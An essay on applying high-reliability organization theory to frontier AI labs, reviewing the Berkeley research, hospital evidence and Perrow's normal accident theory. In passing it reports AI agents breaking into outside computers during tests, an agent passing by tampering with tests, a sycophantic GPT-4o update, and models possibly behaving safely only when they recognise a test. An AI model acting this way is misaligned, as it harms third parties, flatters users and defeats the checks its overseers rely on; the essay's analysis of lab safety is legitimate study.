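# Whether frontier AI labs can function as high-reliability organizations

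## What a high-reliability organization is and what is being asked of AI labs

A high-reliability organization runs a hazardous technology at high capacity with almost no serious failures over long periods. Air traffic control is the usual example, and flight operations on aircraft carriers are another. High-reliability theory, which studies how such organizations avoid serious failures, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and managers have since adopted its vocabulary in hospitals, wildfire crews and finance. Some people concerned with AI safety now want to apply the theory to frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. These companies' business is producing systems that nobody has operated before, so it is far from obvious that a theory based on work such as landing aircraft applies to them.

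In an interview with Vanderbilt University, Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley founders, defined a high-reliability organization as one that works in technically demanding conditions and prevents the errors that lead to catastrophe. A dean of hers once told her this was just good management. She half agreed, but added that the manager of such an organization can report both that production is fine and that people got there very safely. An organization has to do its work as well as avoid catastrophe to meet this definition. A control tower that kept every aircraft on the ground would not qualify despite its spotless record, and neither would an AI lab that stopped training models.

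### The Berkeley project

Four people formed the core of the group. Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps. Gene Rochlin had started as a physicist and written on the politics of plutonium. Roberts, at Berkeley's business school, studied behavior in organizations, and Paul Schulman taught public administration at Mills College.

La Porte and the sociologist Charles Perrow had both served on a commission that followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in certain kinds of complex system. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, recounts that the Berkeley researchers reviewed the literature and reached much the same view, that organizations working under such demands were bound to fail eventually.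 Then they noticed that some were doing far better than expected. Most scholars at the time studied accidents, which are easier to explain afterwards, but the Berkeley group studied organizations that had avoided them.

The researchers deliberately chose their sites: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system; the electric operations and power generation departments of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility; and the peacetime flight operations of a Navy carrier group with two nuclear-powered ships, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. Bourrier says the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was added later, but Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists it among the original three. After a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, managers from the different organizations felt that they all faced the same challenges.

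Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because writing good questions required already knowing roughly what was going on, so the researchers watched the crews instead. Over three years, a team of three went to sea on the two carriers for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another observed the bridge and a third learned from the tower how the crew launched and recovered aircraft. Rochlin later wrote that they were never there to improve things.

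Aircraft carriers were the hardest case to explain. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) pointed out in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that air traffic controllers and grid operators rely on long training, careful selection, stable teams and accumulated experience. A carrier has a young and largely inexperienced crew, replaces half its officers every year, and has to rebuild its working environment from scratch about every eighteen months, yet it performs very well. A young staff and high turnover are therefore evidently not enough, by themselves, to rule out reliability at an AI lab.

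Rochlin and colleagues wrote that devotion to zero error at their sites was "almost matched by performance", and more than twenty years later Christianson, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2011), in *Becoming a high reliability organization*, still described carrier operations as nearly error-free. In 1990 Roberts proposed a rough numerical test, under which an organization counts as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Her test suits a carrier because each landing is another trial of much the same dangerous task.

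The project's design limits what anyone can infer from it. The researchers decided in advance that these were high-reliability organizations and never checked this against a wider sample. Roberts concedes that most work in the field still selects on the dependent variable, meaning that researchers pick organizations for their good record and then look for what they have in common. Without a matched set of organizations that did the same things but still had accidents, nobody can tell which of the common features produced the record. The group also knew little about how its sites had become reliable, except that it took each of them many years. In the 1930s, for example, American air traffic staff were pushing boat-shaped weights across maps and had no direct radio link to the aircraft.

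The researchers also did not study whole organizations. They studied flight operations, which are essential to a carrier but only part of its work. The crew also has to navigate, handle weapons, and house and feed about six thousand people. Roberts worries that by examining only a part, the team may have found a precise answer to the wrong problem. A more hopeful reading is that a highly reliable unit can apparently exist inside a larger organization that nobody has shown to be reliable throughout.

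Rochlin regretted the name "high-reliability organization" because it suggests that an organization has met some fixed standard, when the group had been impressed by a habit of always doubting whether present practice was good enough. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Schulman and the political scientist Arjen Boin later used that phrase more narrowly, for an organization that pursues reliability without meeting the conditions of a high-reliability organization. Meanwhile, the original label became a marketing term. The University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* recommends the practices to ordinary businesses as a way to satisfy customers and keep management talent. The group never counted even NASA as a high-reliability organization, and Bourrier calls it a corruption of the original meaning to apply the name to any organization whose work carries some risk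 to the public.

### Errors, failures and habits

The theory depends on distinguishing hazard, risk and error, which are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. A hazard is a technology's capacity to do great damage to life and property if it fails badly. Risk combines the likelihood of that damage with its size. An error is a mistake or omission in following a procedure or making an operating decision that has an unwanted and perhaps costly result. A system failure happens when errors continue until the technical core, the organization's central production process, breaks down.

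On an aircraft carrier, fuel, weapons and moving aircraft packed onto one deck are a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. Mislaying a tool is an error. If a jet engine sucks in the tool during a launch and the aircraft crashes, that is a system failure. People in high-reliability organizations make errors all the time, but they catch those errors while they are still small. Similarly, an AI model that can break into computer networks is a hazard even if it has never harmed anyone, while a chatbot's wrong answer about a train timetable is an ordinary error. Asking labs to be highly reliable does not mean asking for chatbots that never make such errors.

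Most organizations tolerate failure and learn by trial and error, finding the cause when something goes wrong and correcting it. For a firm that makes shoes or spreadsheets, this is often the cheapest way to improve. In 1993 Rochlin listed six criteria for high-reliability organizations, and three of them show the difference most clearly. Two come from a 1991 article by La Porte and Paula Consolini: the organization must stay reliable to keep its permission to operate, and its people are reluctant to learn their main task by trial and error, for fear that the first error will leave no chance to try again. The third, from Schulman, is that the consequences of failure are so large that managers cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output, as they might trade a little quality for a lower price.

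Under Rochlin's remaining criteria, the public or the market expects high performance as well as safety, and staff must manage the technology in real time, through events that nobody can fully specify beforehand. Outsiders also notice and complain almost at once if either service or safety declines.

In 1999 Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley work early on, turned with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld from the character of these organizations to what their people do from moment to moment. Their paper, which The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarizes, named five habits:

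- Preoccupation with failure: people treat every lapse, and every near miss (a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not), as information about the health of the whole system.
- Reluctance to simplify: they keep more than one interpretation of a situation alive and double-check each other's.
- Sensitivity to operations: they work to hold a shared, current picture of what is going on.
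- Commitment to resilience: they build up the capacity to contain, and recover from, surprises that planning missed.
- Deference to expertise: decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. (The 1999 paper had the less catchy "underspecification of structures".)

### What a frontier AI lab does

Work on a new model usually starts with pretraining. Engineers run a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, for weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips, changing the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of an enormous body of text. Nobody specifies in advance what the model should be able to do, and the staff find out afterwards. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the numbers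 toward whatever scored well. Many of the tasks now have the model work as an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps, such as running code or using the internet, so the model is acting on computers before its training is finished.

Staff and outside testers probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as skill in cyberattack, and for alignment failures, in which it does not pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is not watched. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists twelve companies that have published commitments to evaluate their models for severe risks and to respond with information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. During testing, employees may already be using the model inside the company, where agents write code, run experiments and help build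 its successor. The company then releases the model to the public through an app or a paid programming interface. Some companies also publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and cannot recall them afterward.

If training a model is the lab's technical core, as landing aircraft is the carrier's, the comparison is strained. The carrier's crew repeats an event it knows well, while the lab's staff produce a new model each time, and its dangers can appear at any stage, including before anyone outside the company has seen it.

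### Record, habits, conditions

Someone who asks whether AI labs can be high-reliability organizations may be asking whether labs can match the accident record of existing ones, whether they can adopt the same habits, or whether they meet the conditions under which other organizations achieved that record.

"High reliability" literally refers to a safety record. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe that researchers called the original organizations highly reliable because of their safety history. But Roberts's test, which counts the times an organization could have failed catastrophically and didn't, gives odd results for a lab. A lab does only a few large training runs a year, so by that count it would not reach tens of thousands in anyone's lifetime. It could reach that number very quickly by counting agent sessions, but this would prove little, because a flaw in the model is present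 in every session, which makes thousands of sessions closer to one trial than to thousands. Much of the evidence would also stop applying when the next model arrives.

The habits ask for much less, since they are a matter of conduct and a company could start on them next week. Two posts on the forum LessWrong discuss them in relation to AI companies. *carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* applies the lessons to labs' plans for alignment. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* is favorable to the habits but unsure how well they translate to AI research. It also criticizes Weick and Sutcliffe's book for prescribing changes in culture without reporting that anyone had tried them and found that they worked. The criticism is fair. Because of how the Berkeley group chose its sites, the original research cannot show whether a lab that adopted all five habits would match the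 good record of the organizations studied. Hospitals have made a large effort to adopt these principles, yet Christianson and colleagues, writing about intensive care in 2011, said only that they "hold promise".

The conditions are harder to change, since many of them, such as permission to operate, lie outside the company. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but a failing grade from a nonprofit does not force a company to stop operating. The reviewers also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. Those are improvements in one company's practice and do not change the conditions.

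Other conditions concern what people know about the technology. In a later essay, Schulman argues that error is an important organizing concept for managing hazardous systems with high reliability. An air traffic controller can identify an error when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. When a lab finishes training a model and its staff discover an ability they did not foresee, it is much less clear which decision was the mistake, or whether anyone made one.

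A lab might acquire the habits without ever meeting the conditions, and would then be reliability-seeking in Boin and Schulman's sense. It might also keep a clean record for some years through luck. If the conditions accounted for most of the reliability at the Berkeley sites, the habits could still be worth having, but the gain would be smaller than the label "high-reliability organization" suggests.

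The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organizations' computers during security tests. The agents were under the labs' control, at a stage when a high-reliability organization would be expected to catch an error before it reached anyone else.

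## The habits of reliable organizations, tried on an AI lab

Four of the five habits describe things that staff do during a working day, so one can ask what the same act would look like at a company that trains models. The fifth, deference to expertise, raises a separate problem because AI experts disagree about how dangerous their work is. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made an early attempt to translate the habits to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), which describes each habit more concretely than its label does.

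### Preoccupation with failure

Before flight operations, the crew of an aircraft carrier lines up across the deck and walks its length, picking up bolts, rags and anything else an engine could suck in. A sailor on the Carl Vinson once reported that he had lost a tool on deck. His officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony. If they had punished him, the rest of the crew would have learned not to report their mistakes.

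On Dietterich's account, people in high-reliability organizations assume they could fail in ways they have not yet seen. They study every known failure and near miss, and they take a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021), a review by the Sustainable Minerals Institute, an Australian mining research center, adds that people often take this habit to mean just a good reporting system. Weick and Sutcliffe wanted managers to restate their goals as mistakes that must not occur. A lab that planned to "release the model in June" would also have to write down which kinds of model it must not release in June.

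In a lab, the equivalent of the sailor who reports a missing wrench is an engineer who notices that a training run used the wrong file, or that an agent passed a coding task by tampering with the tests, and tells everyone. Someone with authority then pauses the work until the staff know what happened. Anthropic did something like this in 2025. In its published test report on Claude Opus 4, the company said that early versions of the model had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. Staff found that they had accidentally left out a training dataset, and restoring it largely fixed the problem.

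The sailor knew he had lost something, though, while Anthropic's staff learned of the omission from the model's behavior, after testers had looked for that kind of behavior. If the missing data had concerned something nobody tested for, the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. Everyone on a carrier also knows what a clean deck looks like. A widely used model produces a huge number of odd outputs every day, most of which mean nothing, and no company can stop work over each one. The lab has to decide which ones count as near misses, and it often doesn't understand the model well enough to do that well.

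### Reluctance to simplify

Pilots have a small, everyday version of this habit. When a circuit breaker pops in the cockpit, Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recommends assuming that the aircraft has a real fault, rather than that nothing much is wrong. It also warns against the label "pilot error", since people who accept that explanation tend to stop looking for others. According to Dietterich, organizations keep several explanations under consideration by hiring people with unusual training, rotating them through different jobs, and holding frequent reviews in which colleagues try to find flaws in a decision. These practices cause arguments, so the organizations also value people for getting along with others.

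A lab simplifies when it judges a whole model by a few good scores. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and a sample of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The chatbot began to flatter people, endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. In a public account, it called the release the wrong decision and said a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It also promised to block future releases over qualitative warnings, even when the numbers looked good.

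People in the user trial might have liked the new version because it was better, or because it told them what they wanted to hear. The testers' unease was a reason to take the second, less welcome explanation seriously, and OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have shown which was right. This was an ordinary lapse, and the habit would probably have caught it and delayed the release by a few days.

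A mechanic can open the panel and find out why the breaker popped, but it is harder to find out why a model behaved well on a safety test. The model may be safe, or it may be responding to features that mark the situation as a test, and it would get the same score either way. Researchers are developing ways to read a model's internal workings, but they cannot yet reliably tell these two explanations apart. If nobody can rule out the wrong explanations, collecting more of them will make the staff more humble but won't tell them whether the model is safe.

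### Sensitivity to operations

When the Berkeley researchers first went to sea, they noticed how much everyone talked. During landings the crew constantly exchanges checks and confirmations over several channels at once, most of which sounds like noise to a visitor. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that experienced sailors were monitoring for anything that did not fit, more than listening. Weick and Roberts described a petty officer in charge of the deck who got up an hour early every day to think about the atmosphere he would create there. The Sustainable Minerals Institute points out that he was imagining how particular crew members, with their particular weaknesses, were likely to react to one another, rather than running through the day's tasks. In Dietterich's summary, a small group of people keeps asking whether the system's behavior follows from its known inputs or something else is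 affecting it.

The equivalent in a lab is following a training run, or a model already in public use, closely enough to notice when it goes wrong. In 2019, OpenAI researchers tuning a small language model accidentally reversed the sign of its reward, so training pushed it toward the worst text it could write. They were asleep during the run and noticed the mistake only after it had finished.

Anthropic had a slower failure in the summer of 2025, when three separate faults in the systems that run its Claude models made some of their answers worse. On August 5, one of them began sending a small share of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change at the end of the month greatly increased that share, which reached about 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic did not correct the routing until early September. According to its published review, its regular tests had missed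 the decline. Users had complained, but the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms, so the complaints did not point to any one cause. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

As far as anyone knows, these were ordinary software faults and nobody was hurt. A control room that took a month to find a fault in a running system would still be a poor one. In Anthropic's defense, a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a small decline is easy to miss among the normal variation.

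The comparison with an aircraft carrier fails mainly because of scale. A deck crew recovers one aircraft at a time, while a lab may have thousands of agents working at once, faster than anyone can read their output. Labs therefore use AI models to watch other AI models and alert a person when something looks wrong. That may be the only practical solution, but the people in charge then see only what the monitoring model flags, and it may share the blind spots of the models it monitors. Privacy can also limit what a lab monitors, which isn't a concern on a carrier's deck.

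### Commitment to resilience

Pilots landing on a carrier push the engines to full power at every touchdown, so that if the aircraft's hook misses the wires meant to stop it, the aircraft is still going fast enough to take off and try again. Nuclear plant operators regularly train in a replica of their control room, where instructors give them combinations of faults to handle. Dietterich stresses improvisation, with teams practicing how to combine existing procedures in new ways and quickly form temporary groups to deal with problems nobody planned for.

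xAI's chatbot Grok shows what happens when a company announces this capacity without having it. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization, and promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor its answers around the clock. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. The company blamed a change to the surrounding code, which it said had been active for 16 hours. Whatever monitoring xAI had set up since May, it did not stop the problem quickly. OpenAI took about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o, largely because the previous version was ready to go back into service.

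Both companies could recover because they still controlled the model and because most of the harm came from text. Nobody can take back a model once its weights are public, and shutting down an agent does not undo a break-in it has already carried out. Rehearsal is also limited, because a lab cannot build a simulator of a model it has not yet trained. Engineers, by contrast, build reactor simulators from known physics, so instructors can work out how a plant would respond to a fault.

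A lab can rehearse its own side of the emergency, including who cuts off an agent's access, how long that takes, and who calls the organization that the agent has attacked. These drills are among the easiest parts of the four habits to copy, and running them would not require a better theory of neural networks. Weick and Sutcliffe also advise keeping some resources uncommitted for a crisis, which in a lab would mean leaving expensive chips and engineers partly idle.

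### Whether the habits cause reliability

These lapses suggest that labs could benefit from the habits, but they are weak evidence that the habits would make a lab reliable. The founding research doesn't settle the question either, because the Berkeley group had no similar organizations with worse records to compare with its sites. Without that comparison, it could not tell whether a trait that stood out in a successful organization had caused the success.

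The habits of reliable organizations are loosely defined, so an observer who knows the outcome can find whatever fits it. Investigators of a major accident can usually find a warning that somebody ignored, and may conclude that the organization was not preoccupied with failure. If the accident had not happened, a visitor might have watched the same people at work and praised their vigilance. The theory can be tested fairly only if someone scores the organization before the outcome is known.

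In *The Problem of Defining High Reliability Organisations* (2007), Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, raised the more basic objection that researchers had never set a threshold an organization must pass to count as highly reliable. Roberts's test requires tens of thousands of chances to fail catastrophically, but leaves open what counts as a chance. A chemical plant that could have exploded on any shift in the past forty years would pass, as would many unremarkable plants. Later definitions are looser still. Weick and Sutcliffe described organizations with "fewer than their fair share of accidents", but did not specify a fair share. Hopkins concluded that high-reliability organizations are "very elusive creatures that inhabit the realm of theory more than the real world".

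If no threshold defines a high-reliability organization, an AI lab can claim to be one on the basis of a few good practices, and nobody can show that it is wrong.

Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that these objections count against the proof but leave open whether the habits work. The founders were also more careful than many of their followers. The original project did not claim to prescribe for every organization, and Roberts called her advice to managers tentative. But if the existing proof is set aside, the case for the habits has to rest on organizations that adopted them on purpose.

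The Sustainable Minerals Institute cites a search through nearly 1,500 papers that found a great deal of theory on high reliability, little about putting it into practice, and even less about whether any success had lasted. Only six papers dealt with the process of change. The search found no organization seeking high reliability that had used the questionnaires Weick and Sutcliffe provided for checking their own principles. Outside medicine, one of the more striking cases is a Welsh high school that went from very poor results to national recognition over almost eleven years while using a modified list of twelve characteristics. It is a single school with no comparison, so other factors could explain the improvement.

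### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals were an odd place to try the theory, since Roberts and her colleague Denise Rousseau had explicitly excluded hospital emergency rooms from the category of high-reliability organizations. But hospitals had a strong reason to try it. Chassin and Loeb (2013) wrote in *High-Reliability Health Care* that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout, and that commercial aviation and nuclear power were far safer. Both men worked for the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

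The most useful early evidence comes from a 2019 review by the Evidence Synthesis Program of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system. The review covered nine years of literature and found reports on the effects of these programs at seven health care organizations. Four of the organizations tracked serious safety events, roughly cases in which a departure from standard care seriously harmed a patient, and all four reported large reductions. The programs trained staff to prevent errors, gave leaders separate training, and had selected employees coach their peers. The hospitals also held short safety meetings, investigated the causes of errors more thoroughly and shared the lessons.

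*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) later found eleven studies published from 2016 to 2025 that met its criteria. Three of them compared safety events before and after a program. The table combines the main results from the two reviews.

| Where | Time covered | Serious safety events | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
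| Eight children's hospitals in Ohio | 2 years | Down 55% | None |
| Nationwide Children's Hospital | 2 years | Down 83% | None |
| Cincinnati Children's Hospital | 4 years | Down 67% | None |
| Genesis Health System | 9 years | Down 100% | None |
| 32 children's hospitals | 3 years | Down 32% | None |
| Truman VA hospital | 3 years | No significant change | None |
| 18 VA hospitals | The program and the following year | No significant difference | 121 VA hospitals |

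The VA Evidence Synthesis Program rated the evidence for the first four results as low in strength. No study had a comparison group, and other changes made at the same time, such as the introduction of electronic medical records, could have reduced errors without the five habits. All four programs used the same outside consultant. Many of the hospitals were already performing well, and the studies seldom checked whether staff kept up the new practices. The group of eight Ohio children's hospitals probably includes the ones in Cincinnati and Columbus that appear on their own lines, so the results are not entirely separate.

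The reviewers saw larger reductions in longer programs. The figures support this pattern only loosely, since Nationwide's 83 percent reduction came after two years and Cincinnati's 67 percent reduction after four. In surveys, Cincinnati staff reported better organizational learning and more feedback about errors, but no change in whether the hospital punished mistakes, and less openness with one another. The last two findings are strange if the program worked by making it safe to speak up.

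The VA reviewers recommended starting the program at some hospitals before others, so that the later group could serve as a comparison. The department's own rollout made a similar design possible. *Implementation of a high-reliability organization framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and Essen, 2024) compared the first 18 VA hospitals in the program with 121 others. The 18 gained more on survey measures of teamwork, openness about errors and fair treatment of people who make them, although the advantage in teamwork was small (4.87 points against 4.41). Their staff also reported more safety events. The two groups did not differ in serious safety events, the kind that cause death or permanent injury. Less severe harmful events rose slightly at the 18 hospitals and fell at the others.

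Morales and colleagues think the rise probably reflects better reporting. That is plausible, but it shows how hard these programs are to judge, because an organization that gets better at noticing errors will seem to make more of them. The program could still have reduced serious harm. These events are rare, about one per 10,000 patient days in the earlier studies, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. The department had also chosen its first 18 hospitals partly for their better safety performance, which left them less room to improve.

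Sculli and colleagues ran the pilot at the Truman hospital in Missouri and described it in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022). Over three years, reports of minor events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, and potentially serious events, in which staff prevented severe harm, fell from about 104 to 42. Actual serious events did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues count Truman among the hospitals where serious events fell, but the figures they give do not support this. As is usual in this type of review, they chose not to assess the quality of the studies, so their broadly positive conclusion deserves some caution.

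Another way to test the theory is to ask whether hospitals that follow it more closely do less harm. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, invited 95 children's hospitals to complete a survey and got usable data from 25. A hospital's overall reliability score had no significant relationship with its rate of serious harm. The safety culture component did, with each additional point associated with about 37 percent lower odds of serious harm (plausible range 5 to 58 percent). Because the study tested each component as well as the overall score, and included so few hospitals, a single positive result could be due to chance.

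The better-designed of these studies found smaller effects. Those that followed hospitals over time without a comparison group found the large reductions, and the one with comparison hospitals found none. The programs do seem to get staff to report more and to feel safer doing so. That might help an AI lab a lot, since many of its problems begin with something that nobody noticed or mentioned. It is unclear from the hospital studies whether the programs also reduce serious failures, and a lab would find this even harder to determine because it has far fewer comparable events to count. A lab should also expect its incident numbers to rise at first, which may be unwelcome if it is about to publish them.

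The programs also cost money. Nationwide increased its quality improvement staff from 8 to 33 people in five years, and the budget rose from $690,000 to $3.3 million. These sums are trivial for a frontier lab, where the main burden would be the time engineers and researchers spent on the programs.

### How the argument reached AI

Dietterich's note appeared in 2018, before chatbots were widely used, and he was thinking mostly about organizations that use AI, such as police forces, hospitals and navies. He started from the idea that powerful technology magnifies human mistakes. He cited a report that the US Navy had adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. He argued that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organization.

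He drew lessons for both sides. AI systems should monitor themselves and their surroundings for anomalies, combine varied models so that one model's error does less damage, and direct problems to the people best able to handle them. They should also watch the human team for overconfidence or complacency, and have the power to halt operations when they detect either. This last idea is complicated by the fact that staff now have to watch the AI systems too.

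Dietterich also said that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. His example was face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to find 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alerts were wrong. He thought a police force could manage this by having people check every alert, but an officer in an armed confrontation, with the same software in a body camera, could not. Applied to a lab, his rule would mean not releasing a model, or not even training it, if the company could not show that it could handle the errors. His note did not discuss whether the five habits had ever been shown to work.

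The comparison with nuclear power has another weakness. Reactor engineers have had serious accidents despite relying on well-established physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of why a large neural network behaves as it does. The habits may still be worth adopting for a narrower purpose. If some accidents are going to happen anyway, the most valuable habits are those that keep a small accident from becoming a large one.

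In 2022 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, spent about ten hours reading about high-reliability organizations before writing *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*. He thought several of their principles would probably transfer to AI companies, such as tracking failures, auditing current practice and not oversimplifying. His main doubt was about feedback. Nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals try to do roughly the same thing over and over, and their mistakes tend to show up quickly. Research doesn't work like that, and he suspected that designing new aircraft or working with dangerous pathogens was a better comparison.

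He was also suspicious of the best hospital result, Genesis's fall to zero serious events over nine years. Which events count as serious there depends on how the hospital defines its standard of care, so a hospital could improve the figure without improving the care. But he wrote that if the result was real, it was at least an example of an industry becoming safer on purpose.

In 2023 he used the Genesis figures to make a different argument, that organizations take years to become reliable and AI labs should therefore start early. In a later review of his own work, he was unsure whether this use was reasonable, but still thought the figures suggested a minimum for how long such a change might take. The other hospital programs don't fit that reading well, because two of them reported large reductions within two years. Genesis took nine years to reach zero, but if those two programs' figures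 are right, a lab might get a good part of the benefit much sooner.

Arnold then spent a couple of months trying to find out why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not emphasizing high reliability more. He wrote that the effort petered out. Anthropic later published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous models. Its levels reminded him of those biology labs use, and he could not decide whether the policy would have real effect or was mostly for show.

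## The view that some accidents cannot be organized away

If Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is right, a lab could adopt all five habits, keep them up for years and still have a catastrophe. The theory holds that in some systems the worst accidents arise from how the parts connect, and that careful staff cannot remove this danger. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought they were inevitable, as death is, although he did not expect them to be frequent.

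### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which began in one of the plant's two reactors at about four in the morning on March 28, 1979. The reactor had two loops of water. One carried heat away from the core under high pressure, and the other took up that heat, turned to steam and drove a turbine. During routine work on a filter, the pumps that fed the turbine's loop stopped. The turbine shut down and backup pumps started, as designed, but someone had left two valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. A maintenance tag hid one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed.

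Heat built up in the core's cooling loop, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and the cooling water began to drain away. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had shut, but the light responded only to the electrical command, not the valve's position. The gauges also seemed contradictory, with pressure in the loop falling while the water level in the tank that regulates it appeared to rise. The operators had been trained above all not to let that tank overfill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had come on automatically. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve behind the stuck one. About half of the core melted, although very little radiation escaped.

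A presidential commission criticized the operators at Three Mile Island, among others, but Perrow thought that nobody in their position could have understood the plant in time. The faulty filter, forgotten valve, stuck valve and misleading light were all ordinary problems, and the disaster happened because they occurred together.

### Perrow's argument

Perrow traced the accident to two properties of the plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes one of them, interactive complexity, as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts that lead to events operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. On an assembly line, a broken station holds up the next one and everybody can see why. But the staff at Three Mile Island could not look into the core and knew its state only through instruments, so a fault in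 an instrument looked just like a fault in the reactor.

Tight coupling means that a change in one part of a system quickly changes the rest. A reactor core keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, so the operators could not shut everything down and take a day to think.

Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. Loose coupling gives people time to understand what is going wrong in a complex system, and simplicity lets them anticipate and drill for failures in a tightly coupled one. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine faster than anyone can make sense of them. Perrow called the result a system accident.

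The two properties also call for opposite kinds of control. When parts interact unexpectedly, the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and change their minds, so authority should be decentralized. When one event leads straight to the next, there is no time for this, and everyone must immediately carry out a response that someone at the top has already prescribed. Perrow concluded that no organization could properly do both. The operators at Three Mile Island followed a standard rule about the tank, but the rule was wrong for a situation its writers had not imagined. Improvising might have gone no better, since they believed the relief valve was shut.

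Perrow thought that adding safety equipment often made matters worse, because each safeguard is one more part that can fail and interact with the others. Dulac and colleagues repeat the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Extra protection also tempts managers to run the system harder.

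Perrow drew the political conclusion that society should not build a system that has both properties and whose accidents would be catastrophic. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but he thought air travel and chemical plants were worth keeping and improving.

### Sagan and the nuclear arsenal

Perrow wrote mostly about technology and structure. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, added reasons for accidents that come from how organizations behave. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he examined the American nuclear forces, which looked like a good case for high-reliability theory because they had money, strict discipline and no accidental nuclear explosions. But he found a long series of close calls in the archives.

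In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and signaled the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The danger came from the alarm, which was itself a safety measure.

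Another case concerned a radar station at Thule, Greenland, which was there to detect a Soviet missile attack. The Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, which would have looked much like an attack.

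Sagan's explanation was partly that goals conflicted. Senior officers cared about safety, but they also wanted forces that could launch quickly, and units had interests of their own. Strong discipline and loyalty, which the Berkeley group admired, can also lead a unit to hide its mistakes from outsiders. Learning from near misses is hard because their causes are often unclear, the people who write the reports may be the ones who would take the blame, and secrecy keeps the lessons from other units. An AI lab has some of the same reasons for silence, since a candid account of an incident could help competitors or opposing lawyers.

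### The Berkeley group's reply

La Porte and Consolini's 1991 article used observations of aircraft carriers to answer Perrow's point about control. Rank decides most things during routine work. When flight operations get busy, authority shifts to whoever is handling the aircraft, and senior officers defer to juniors. In emergencies the crew can foresee, everyone follows a practiced script. The same crew moves between these arrangements all the time, which Perrow's argument seems to rule out. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), which applies both theories to AI, summarizes the answer as decentralized decisions under centralized policy and culture. People who share goals and a concern for safety can act separately without working against each other.

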